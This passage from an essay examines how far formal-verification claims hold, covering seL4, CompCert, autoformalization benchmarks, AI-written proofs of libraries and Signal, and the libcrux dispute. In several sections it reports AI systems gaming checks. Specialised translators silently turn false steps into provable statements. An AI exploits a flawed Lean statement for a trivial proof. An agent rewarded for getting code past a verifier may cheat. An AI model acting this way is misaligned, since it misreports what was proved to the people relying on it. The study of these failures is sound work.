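Verification remained mainly a research activity for years after VIPER. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025) observed in *Prediction* that it was still uncommon among industrial engineers, even those who worked on medical devices and aircraft. But by then researchers had verified some substantial systems, and other people had had time to look for faults in them. The best known of these systems is the microkernel seL4.

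In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving the central theorem, which covers about 8,700 lines of C. It states that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. Because the specification never allows a crash, the kernel cannot crash through a programming error such as using an invalid pointer or writing past the end of a buffer. It also cannot get stuck in an endless loop while handling a request. The team later proved, for particular configurations, that a program cannot read or change data unless the system's access rules permit it.

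The team recorded 16 defects found by testing and using the C code before verifying it, and another 144 found through the proof. None of the 144 was a deep error in an algorithm. Most were ordinary slips, such as failing to check a value that a user had supplied, and slips of this kind often become security holes.

In 2015, seL4 also did well against human attackers. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter on top of seL4. Professional hackers received access to one compartment of the system, which ran Linux and a camera, and had six weeks to break out and disrupt the flight, but failed. The test proves nothing about other attacks, but it suggests that the property established by the theorem mattered in practice.

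In January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, an attack on many Intel processors and some others. A processor is supposed to stop an ordinary program from reading the kernel's memory. The affected chips blocked such reads, but only after briefly using the forbidden data, which left traces that a program could recover by timing its own memory accesses. seL4's confidentiality proof did not cover leaks through timing, so the attack did not contradict the theorem, but the developers still had to change the version for Intel-type processors. The case clearly illustrates Fetzer's objection, because the program matched its specification but the processor did something that the proof's description of it left out.

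### CompCert and six years of random tests

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. Its main theorem states that if a C program has well-defined behaviour and CompCert compiles it successfully, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. The C standard leaves the effect of many mistakes undefined, and the theorem does not cover programs that contain such mistakes.

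Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested this compiler alongside ordinary ones in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. Each generated program prints a number computed from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. Correct compilers should all produce programs that print the same number, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

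"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

They found bugs in CompCert too. Some were in the unverified front end, which translates source text into the form the verified part works on. Another involved CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. When a function needed a very large amount of stack space, CompCert could generate an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for that number, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so the proof succeeded anyway. The developers had expected the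 assembler, the next tool in the chain, to catch such values.

The researchers found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, where most optimisation happens and where the other compilers had many of their bugs. By early 2011, after fixes to the front end, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time. CompCert does fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong, which probably explains part of the difference but can hardly explain all of it.

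People on both sides of the argument often quote the study, since it found bugs in a "verified" compiler but also produced some of the best evidence for verification. In a social media post, Regehr (2026) wrote that people both overestimate and underestimate formal methods, but that he finds overselling more harmful to the field.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines fail. Such systems are very hard to get right, and testers cannot try every order in which messages might arrive, so distributed systems are natural candidates for proof. By 2017, research groups had published three implementations with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington, and Chapar from MIT.

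*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues, reported 16 bugs in three such systems, found by reading and testing the code. Some could crash a server, and others could return wrong results to clients.

| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| The shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
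| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The distributed protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the shims broke assumptions that the proofs relied on. In Verdi, the code that packed a client's request into a message mishandled special characters, so a client could slip an extra command into the data and the server would carry it out. Chapar could become inconsistent if the network delivered the same packet twice, which real networks sometimes do. The bugs in the tools were fewer but more alarming. IronFleet's build program could report that the code had passed verification when the prover it relied on had crashed.

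The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement. The protocols were the hard part, and the proof teams had spent most of their effort on them. But a failure elsewhere in the server could still harm a customer or help an attacker, so a company that advertised "a verified database" based on such a proof would mislead people.

### Where the failures clustered

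In the compiler and the distributed systems, outsiders mostly found bugs where verified code interacted with something else, such as a parser, a network or a processor. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a toolkit to test the few assumptions on which the verified code depended, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing only this boundary takes much less effort than testing a whole system. Developers can also verify more of the system, as CompCert's developers did when they added a verified parser after the Csmith study. The 2026 dispute over Cryspen's library libcrux also concerned code at the boundary of a proof.

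VIPER fits this pattern less well. Nobody found a fault in the chip, but it was described as more fully proven than it was. A buyer who checked only for bugs, or only whether a proof existed, would have missed the problem. The buyer needed to know how far down the table of levels the proof went, and could have found this in Cohn's published reports.

These systems have a very good record within the limits of what was proved. The proofs removed 144 defects from seL4 and seem to have kept a whole class of optimisation errors out of CompCert. None of the bugs described here came from verified code that broke its specification while the assumptions held. The Titanic effect has some support, since several of the distributed systems' servers crashed on fairly ordinary events that their designers had assumed would not happen. But nothing in these cases suggests that the systems would have been safer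 without the proofs.

The 1979 critics were also wrong to say that no community could form around program proofs. One did, although its members spent little time reading the proofs. They examined specifications and assumptions, tried to break the existing systems, and built new ones on top of them. Keles points out that seL4 and CompCert earned their reputations this way. He adds that people took "formally verified" to mean something substantial because a researcher who had proved a trivial property would have lost the respect of colleagues. He guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. The number of reviewers has not grown nearly as fast, so most of the new theorems will reach customers before any independent expert has read them.

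## Does the proved statement say what the customer thinks it says?

A proof can be valid and still not establish the claim that matters to the customer. The proved property may be too weak, as with the sorting program that always returned an empty list. The theorem's conditions may be impossible to meet, so it covers no inputs. The mathematical model may describe a different program from the one being sold. Or someone, possibly an AI, may have changed the statement until it could be proved.

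Altered statements have become a bigger worry with autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary language or code into formal statements. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it cannot detect a mistranslation.

### Weak promises and impossible conditions

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output.

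*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a postcondition that is too weak. A function takes a collection of lists and should return one of the shortest. The AI-written postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepted the proof.

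A faulty precondition can be worse. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so if no input can meet the precondition, every postcondition follows and the proof is vacuous. The contradiction can be much harder to spot than a requirement that a list be both empty and longer than three items.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, show one that depends on a single declaration. The step to translate into Lean was: 3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 51. This is false, because

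$$3^{x+2} = 3^x \cdot 3^2 = 5 \cdot 9 = 45.$$

Lean needs to know what kind of number *x* is. Kimina, a small AI model trained for this sort of translation, declared it a natural number, which gave the following statement:

$$\text{for every natural number } x,\quad \text{if } 3^x = 5 \text{ then } 3^{x+2} = 51$$

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. None of them is 5, so the condition never holds and the statement is provable. It would be just as provable with 52 or a million in place of 51. When Kimina received the correct step, with 45, it declared *x* a real number, as it should have (*x* is about 1.465).

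### Translators that correct mistakes

Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction", and built their benchmark to measure how common it is. They took 1,179 chains of mathematical reasoning that human experts had marked as free of errors and split them into 12,784 steps. An AI model then wrote a subtly false version of each step. On average, three AI judges classified 97.8 percent of these versions as false, and a human check of 219 items broadly supported their judgments. Eight AI systems translated the true and false steps into Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove or refute every translation. A faithful translation of a true step should be provable, and a faithful translation of its false version should be refutable.

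All four systems specially trained for translation often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them on true steps, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) did it much less. This is probably because training the specialised systems to produce correct Lean proofs rewards them for fixing errors as they translate.

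The silent corrections this benchmark reports are nearly always real, because in each case Lean has accepted a proof of something that should have been false. A good score is weaker evidence of a faithful translation, since a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every true step and "0 = 1" for every false one would score perfectly without translating any of the steps' content.

The same thing happened with real students. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 percent). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the matrices no longer had compatible dimensions. Lean could not compile the mistaken step, so the system revised its translation until it compiled, which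 removed the student's mistake. A vendor who quoted only the 2 percent rate would omit the incorrect steps, which the check exists to catch.

A program verifier can report success even when a proof depends on unproved assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes an attempt to have an AI agent verify a family of related Rust programs using Verus. Some weakened specifications went unnoticed because the proofs used "assume" statements, which tell the verifier to take a fact as given, and lemmas that relied on unverified functions. Verus still reported the results as verified.

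### How often the translation is wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's mathematical library, read Lean's error messages and try again. Lean could compile 87.2 percent of the translations, which means they were well-formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent of the 227 as faithful to the textbook. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. A majority of the reviewers found 54 of them wrong and thought the judges had been too strict about the other 13. So at least 27 percent of the translations that compiled did not mean what the textbook meant.

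Some of these errors are hard to see even for a reader who knows the mathematics. In one textbook statement, any nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The translation is almost word for word, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

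Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with and without each of its tools. When it had no other tools, access to Lean's error messages raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127, but also raised the number that compiled with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76. The feedback was useful, but it made compilation weaker evidence of faithfulness. Without it, 83 percent of the compiled statements were faithful, compared with 63 percent with it. Needing many steps was also a bad sign. When the agent had feedback, the judges accepted 83 percent of the results it finished within two steps, but only 12 percent of those that took 19 to 24 steps.

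Newer AI models do far better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled about 95 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted 83 percent of each model's translations, compared with 21 percent of its own single attempts. A second review, also by AI models, found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 had rejected. The true error rate is unknown because nobody rechecked the accepted translations. The textbooks are public, so the models may also have seen them in training. Even so, translating textbook mathematics no longer seems to be the main difficulty.

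Software requirements are messier. For *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from the programming-competition site Codeforces. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right. The other two leading models tested got 51 and 58 percent, and open-weight models got about a quarter. A model that can write a program may still specify it wrongly. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems but solved 153 of them in ordinary Python.

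Wang and colleagues ran the larger study, with 13,716 AI-generated files for 762 tasks, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. For each file that Verus accepted, they checked whether the specification was vacuous, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether it was equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3 percent of the accepted files passed all three checks. The others aren't necessarily wrong, because the last check flags any specification that Verus fails to prove equivalent, and some of those may be equivalent anyway. Of the accepted files, 23.6 percent failed the check on sample inputs and outputs, which is a safer figure to quote. The study also found that the AI models and methods with the highest acceptance rates did not consistently write the best specifications, so a vendor's acceptance rate is a poor basis for comparing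 products.

### A model of some other system

Large systems raise a further difficulty, because verifying one often starts with a separate mathematical description of how it behaves. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can write such descriptions for eleven real systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to the software that keeps groups of servers in agreement. The descriptions are in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. A program called a model checker can explore the states that a TLA+ description allows and look for any that break a safety rule.

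The benchmark scores whether the description is valid TLA+, whether it runs, whether it matches the real code, and whether it satisfies the properties the system should have. To measure the match, the researchers log what the real system does and check whether the description allows the same steps.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports a later rerun of the benchmark with newer AI models. The leading models scored near 100 percent on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on matching the code and 41 percent on the required properties. The benchmark's developers had seen the reason months before, when they asked Claude to describe Etcd, a data store that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude's description was very close to the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and left out most of Etcd's own details.

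Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had two errors. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server stores one vote from each of the others and overwrites it when a new one arrives. The AI's version kept both votes, so it allowed situations that never occur in the real system. It also didn't let a server handle a message from a later election round than its own. Real servers routinely handle such messages after updating their round number.

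For a buyer, a description that leaves out something the real system does is more dangerous than one that includes impossible situations. The model checker never examines the missing behaviour, so the system can pass with a serious bug there. Impossible situations mostly cause false alarms, which engineers will investigate.

These scores are for AI models working without specialised tools. According to SIGOPS, Specula, an agent the same team is developing for this task, now gets full marks on matching the code and on the required properties. Full marks still depend on which behaviour the researchers recorded. In one run, the recordings contained no use of one of a lock's operations, so the check could not test that operation.

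### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) wrote on a forum for Lean users, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, had proved problem 124 "all by itself". Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute" (quoted in Mindplex, *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*).

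Within the hour, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied on the forum that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the Lean statement was the right one. Less than three hours later, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the question and Aristotle had proved the easier one. In both, the question is roughly whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain given bases, with no power of the same base used twice. The sum can include 1, the zeroth power of every base, in the easier version but not in the harder one, where more of the small powers can be excluded too.

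The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues. The easier one appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections that Erdős published in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly there, though he called this pure speculation. The mathematician Terence Tao explained in a comment that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that without it the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Bloom put the easier version at about the level of a mathematics competition problem.

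The proof was correct, and Bloom confirmed that the formal statement matched a question Erdős had really asked. Harmonic's mathematician Boris Alexeev had claimed only a faithful version of the conjecture as the website stated it. The discrepancy was between the website's wording and the earlier paper's, both in ordinary prose, and it took someone who knew the paper to notice it. A company can end up in the same position if it faithfully formalises a requirements document that omits something.

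Other Erdős problems had flaws in different places. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of number 480 by exploiting an error in the Lean statement. The original wording of number 728 allowed what Tao described as unwanted "trivial" solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Bloom had dealt with such ambiguities for years by choosing the most sensible version of each unclear problem. AI has since settled much harder Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, so these cases are weak evidence of what AI can prove today.

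### Ways to test a specification

The obvious safeguard is for a subject expert to read the specification while the kernel checks the proof. It is better still for the expert to write the specification. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but formalised the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", in Tao's words (reproduced in FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*).

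Human readers are less reliable than this suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75 percent of the disputed translations. The majority also approved two translations that Lean showed to be wrong, one of which had dropped a condition the theorem needed. A reviewer also has to read the definitions behind the statement to catch problems like the zero matrix.

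AI reviewers are cheaper but have their own faults. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. An AI reviewer may also lack the surrounding text that determines what a statement means. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) withheld that text for 146 items, and Astra recognised only 28.2 percent of the undecidable items as such.

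An AI judge's rejections also become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of the translations are bad, 79 percent of its rejections are correct. If 1 percent are bad, only 8 percent are correct, and a person who has to check every rejection will soon stop doing so.

A specification can also be tested like a program, on cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues check that it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For example, a function that finds the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list should return position 1 when searching for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero. A specification that requires only that there be a 20 at the returned position will also accept 3, so testing it with that wrong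 output shows that it is too weak.

A vendor's demonstration on correct examples is not enough, because a specification that accepts them may also accept cases it should reject. When Agarwal and colleagues tested only with cases that should be accepted, GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to get 77 percent of its specifications right. Adding cases that a specification should reject lowered this to 58 percent. Good examples of cases to reject are hard to find. Codeforces has many because its competitors try to break one another's programs, but most companies have nothing like it. A finite set of cases can also miss errors. Of the specifications that passed the sample inputs and outputs in the study by Wang and colleagues, Verus could prove only 63.2 percent equivalent to the reference.

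Vacuous proofs are easier to catch. The customer can ask whoever wrote the theorem for one concrete input that meets all its conditions, with a proof that it does. No natural number *x* satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so this request would have exposed Kimina's mistranslation. Wang and colleagues automate the search for vacuity by using Verus to try to prove that a precondition is always false or a postcondition always true. If Verus finds a proof, the condition is vacuous, but if it fails, a proof may still exist. Both methods catch only total vacuity. A specification that permits only the empty list would pass, so the example should be an input that the customer recognises as ordinary business.

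Translating the formal statement back into plain language helps customers who can't read Lean, but only if the translation keeps the awkward details. An attentive reader might notice the fault in "If *x* is a natural number and 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51", but not in a paraphrase that drops the words "natural number". The experts who assessed *LeanSide* found four cases in which the back-translation was unfaithful, and in three of them the Lean version also contained an error. The back-translator should at least not see the original sentence, because it may simply repeat it.

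The most demanding method is for two people or teams to write the specification separately and then try to prove that each version implies the other. If the proof fails, either or both versions may be wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious and judged 36 of those 61 probably defective. When they restored a guarantee missing from one reference, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

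Agreement between two formalisations is good evidence only if their authors would make different mistakes. Two AI models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. People who start from the same document also share its omissions. Two mathematicians who separately formalised Erdős's 1997 wording would have agreed with each other, but neither would have stated the problem from 1996.

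## How much of the product does the proof cover?

Even with the right specification, a proof covers only part of the code that customers usually run. Announcements often make this unclear, because a company can write "we verified X" whether the proof covers all of X or only a small program that calls one of X's functions.

### 123 libraries and 239 test programs

In OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved theorems about 239 small test programs that call functions in 123 open-source libraries, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. Claude proved that each program, given any input under 64 MB, exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Smith (2026) reported on the project in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* under a headline about verifying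 the 123 libraries, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the libraries themselves had been proved correct.

The test programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software to find bugs. To test a library this way, a developer writes a short program, called a fuzz target, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude's proofs cover every possible input below the limit, while fuzzing tries only some inputs. Developers tend to write fuzz targets for the functions that read untrusted data, where a memory error is most dangerous.

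But the libraries have only about two targets each, and a large library may offer hundreds of functions. The theorems don't cover code that no target reaches. They also don't cover anything a library does wrong without crashing, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could pass.

The proofs also cover only RISC-V machine code, in programs that run a single thread, have a fixed memory budget and contain all their library code in one file. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people don't use the libraries this way. Most people run them on x86 or ARM processors, in programs that load glibc, the usual standard library on Linux, when they start. The programs in OSS-Verify use musl, a smaller standard library.

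A mistake in source code that all the versions share would probably have blocked the RISC-V proof, so the proof is decent evidence about that code in the x86 version, but it is no evidence about code that exists only there. Leip's example is strcmp, a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version glibc uses on the x86 chip in Leip's project has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The model also has only one thread, so the theorems don't rule out bugs on a busy server in which two threads corrupt each other's data.

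### Patched code, published proofs and line counts

Claude found and patched bugs during the work, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. The proof does not cover unpatched versions, which still contain those bugs.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. It has invited outsiders to check them. EconoTimes mentions no published proofs about patched code. Anthropic may have held them back because they would point attackers to bugs that many users have not yet fixed, but outsiders would then have to take those results on trust. The specifications for the failed targets are also useful because the figures of 123 and 239 count only successes, and calculating a success rate requires knowing how many targets Claude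 attempted.

Smith's headline figure of 180 million lines averages about 750,000 per target. Keles puts the project's output at a billion lines, so the two counts presumably include different things. Neither count shows how much library code the proofs cover, because a clumsy proof of a weak property can be longer than a neat proof of a strong one.

Anthropic's post opens by calling for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs", a much bigger goal than these theorems achieve. The same post has a chapter on limitations, and Keles commends it for stating what the proofs leave out and what they assume. A buyer who read only the opening or the headlines would think the proofs cover more than they do.

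### Signal and a single x86 program

Google DeepMind attempted a much richer property. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to machine instructions. The technical report, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, lists four properties:

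- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.
- Authentication: messages really come from the person they appear to come from.
- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.

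Signal's users care about these properties much more directly than about whether a test program exits normally. But the proofs are again about a test program, a small command-line tool linked to Signal's library, libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they cover one-to-one conversations and exclude key generation. Excluding key generation is important because an attacker who can predict a phone's keys can read its messages however good the protocol is. The proofs also don't cover group chats or the app that people install on their phones.

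The assumptions also differ from one property to another. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key. A computational proof is more realistic. It allows the attacker any practical calculation and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the underlying cryptographic methods, which it assumes nobody can do. DeepMind's computational proofs deal with attackers who have ordinary computers. The only proof against a future quantum computer is symbolic, and it covers only the secrecy of the handshake. An advertisement that called Signal "mathematically proven secure against quantum computers" would therefore overstate what has been proven, even though the theorem is machine-checked.

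Kohli and Chaudhuri give the length of the proofs as over three million lines, and Chaudhuri and colleagues give it as about 6.5 million. The more useful number is the roughly 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that the proofs depend on. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but people have to judge whether those 26,000 lines are right. That is about three times as much text as the C code of seL4.

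DeepMind's team tested part of this trusted material by putting two historical bugs back into test copies of the program. They obtained machine-checked proofs that each bug violated a security theorem, so the specification is strong enough to exclude both, though two is a small sample.

Leip describes a Lean proof by the security firm Zellic and a partner called V12 that covers one x86 program from the moment Linux starts it, through glibc's start-up code, to its exit. The proof applies only if the processor is the one in the team's own virtual machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it allows a run to crash in glibc's start-up code before that. A program that crashed on every start would therefore satisfy the theorem, though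 anyone could rule that out by running it once. Leip calls the release a research preview and gives these conditions in the announcement, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a verified product.

| | OSS-Verify | AlphaProof Code | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Normal exit, with no memory error or failed assertion | Secrecy and authentication of messages against defined attackers | Runs that reach the main function end in a specified way |
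| Object | 239 compiled test programs that call 123 libraries | One compiled test program linked to libsignal | One compiled program, including glibc |
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit ARM | 64-bit x86, one particular CPU |
| Outside the proof | Larger inputs, several threads, other ways of calling the libraries | Key generation, group chats, the Signal app | Several threads, crashes during start-up, outside interference |
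| Checker | Rocq | Lean | Lean |

All three projects prove theorems about compiled machine code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Keles points out that the base is still large, because the proofs depend on descriptions of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program, and both descriptions need to be checked separately.

### Thirteen bugs in libraries marketed as verified

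The dispute over libcrux concerns software that customers can already install. Cryspen makes libcrux, a library of cryptographic functions, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Kobeissi, who calls the company "CE Labs", reports thirteen vulnerabilities across the two, nine of them in unverified code.

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, works in the same field as Cryspen. It does cryptographic audits and has written its own implementation of Kyber, the scheme on which the ML-KEM standard is based. That is a good reason to be cautious about his account of Cryspen's motives. It matters much less for the bugs, since he submitted fixes that anyone can compare with the code.

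Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* explains several of the bugs. In one, reported in November 2025 by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, libcrux generated different keys from the same starting value on two computers. Some ARM chips have special instructions for computing SHA-3, a hash function that both ML-KEM (a standard for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA (a standard for digital signatures) use. For chips without them, libcrux had substitute code that nobody had verified. That code passed the wrong arguments and produced wrong hashes, so two machines could fail to agree on a key or reject each other's signatures.

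A second bug was in how hpke-rs counts messages. The encryption needs a different number, called a nonce, for every message, and an attacker who sees two messages with the same nonce may be able to recover their contents. The library derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter, which runs out after about 4.3 billion messages. It checked for overflow by comparing the counter with a value far too large for 32 bits, so the check could never detect an overflow. The debugging version of the program would have stopped when the counter ran out, but in the released version the counter would have silently returned to zero and the library would have started repeating nonces.

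The third involved AES-GCM, a common encryption method that also detects tampering. The verified decryption function in libcrux correctly returns an error when someone has altered a message. The unverified code that called it crashed on any error, and the correct handling was commented out on the next line. An attacker could therefore stop the program with one malformed message.

Another of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal, because versions of the code for different processors ordered the bytes in a number differently.

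Formal verification seems able to catch at least two of the bugs that Symbolic Software found in early 2026, although Symbolic Software concludes that it isn't designed to catch bugs of those kinds. hax, the tool with which Cryspen verifies its Rust code, can be used to prove that a program never crashes with an error. An attempt to prove this for the AES-GCM wrapper would have failed at the faulty line, and an attempt to prove that the message counter never overflows would also have failed. Cryspen had the technique it needed but had not applied it to that code.

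### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan responded for Cryspen on 12 February 2026, arguing that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. He wrote that over a decade and several projects, bugs had repeatedly turned up in wrappers, interface code and stand-ins for particular platforms, while large verified components had stayed free of them. He had introduced the SHA-3 bug himself, in code that never ran on the modern ARM machines he had used for testing. At the time of writing, nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, and he invited people to look for one.

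He also denies that Cryspen hides the limits. The documentation for each part of libcrux lists which modules and properties the company has proved, and he says he always explains them to customers. The library is a pre-release, with version numbers below 0.1, and he advises anyone considering it to first ask the developers whether it is mature enough.

This is a good defence of the method, and Kobeissi's own count supports it, since most of the bugs he found were outside the verified code. It defends Cryspen's marketing less well. Symbolic Software quotes the company's descriptions of libcrux as a library that "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". Customers install the wrappers along with the verified modules, and they can't tell from either phrase that the wrappers are unproved. Bhargavan doesn't discuss the slogans, but he says the company had begun that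 week to revise its website and documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of fixing the SHA-3 bug without announcing it, and says the only security advisory came from an outsider, Joe Birr-Pixton. In reply, Bhargavan promises clearer policies on reporting vulnerabilities and issuing advisories, but does not address that episode.

### Errors inside the boundary

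Kobeissi later rewrote his paper, and the June 2026 version reports four errors in the specifications and proofs themselves. Three concern ML-KEM: a wrong constant in the step that expands compressed numbers, a missing conversion step (the inverse of a transform that speeds up multiplication), and a false proof about turning data into bytes. The fourth concerns ML-DSA on Intel-type processors, where the proofs take the behaviour of certain fast instructions (AVX2) as axioms. The specification of multiplication was wrong, which undermines the proofs that rely on it.

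An error in a specification can expose a gap in a proof. Suppose the specification contains the wrong constant and the program the right one. A sound checker cannot then accept a complete proof that the two always agree. If a proof was accepted despite the error, either the program contains the same mistake or some step between program and specification was assumed or never checked. For libcrux, the second explanation seems likelier, because Cryspen tests it on published inputs with known correct outputs, which would probably reveal a wrong constant in the program.

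The four errors don't necessarily contradict Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, because the program may give the right answers even where its specification or proof is wrong. But a company that charges extra for a proof has sold something defective if the proof is invalid.

A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines hax itself. The tool translates Rust programs in 35 stages into F*, a language for writing and checking proofs, so the proofs are about the translation. Kobeissi identifies three kinds of gap. The translation can change the program's meaning. Some operations enter the proof as axioms without specifying their results. Developers can also use built-in features to assume facts that nobody has proved.

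Kobeissi wrote five flawed cryptographic programs to demonstrate these gaps. All of them compile, pass their functional tests and go through the translation without a warning. He designed them to deceive, so they aren't evidence that libcrux contains similar flaws. But they show that a translation without warnings is weak evidence of correctness when the code's author has a reason to cheat. An AI agent might have such a reason if its developers reward it for getting code through the tool.

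Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libraries with the verified cryptography that Amazon's cloud business publishes. He found the same types of failure in both, but the companies differed greatly in how well they documented what their proofs covered and whether they reran the proofs automatically. Companies can copy the better practices without new mathematics.

### How to draw the boundary

A reviewer starts with the file that the customer runs, because the vendor's collection of proofs shows only the parts that have proofs. The reviewer lists everything that goes into the file and everything it needs while running, then marks each part as proved, assumed correct in the proof, or neither. Bhargavan's post has enough detail to make a rough version of this list for libcrux.

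| Part of libcrux | Status | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
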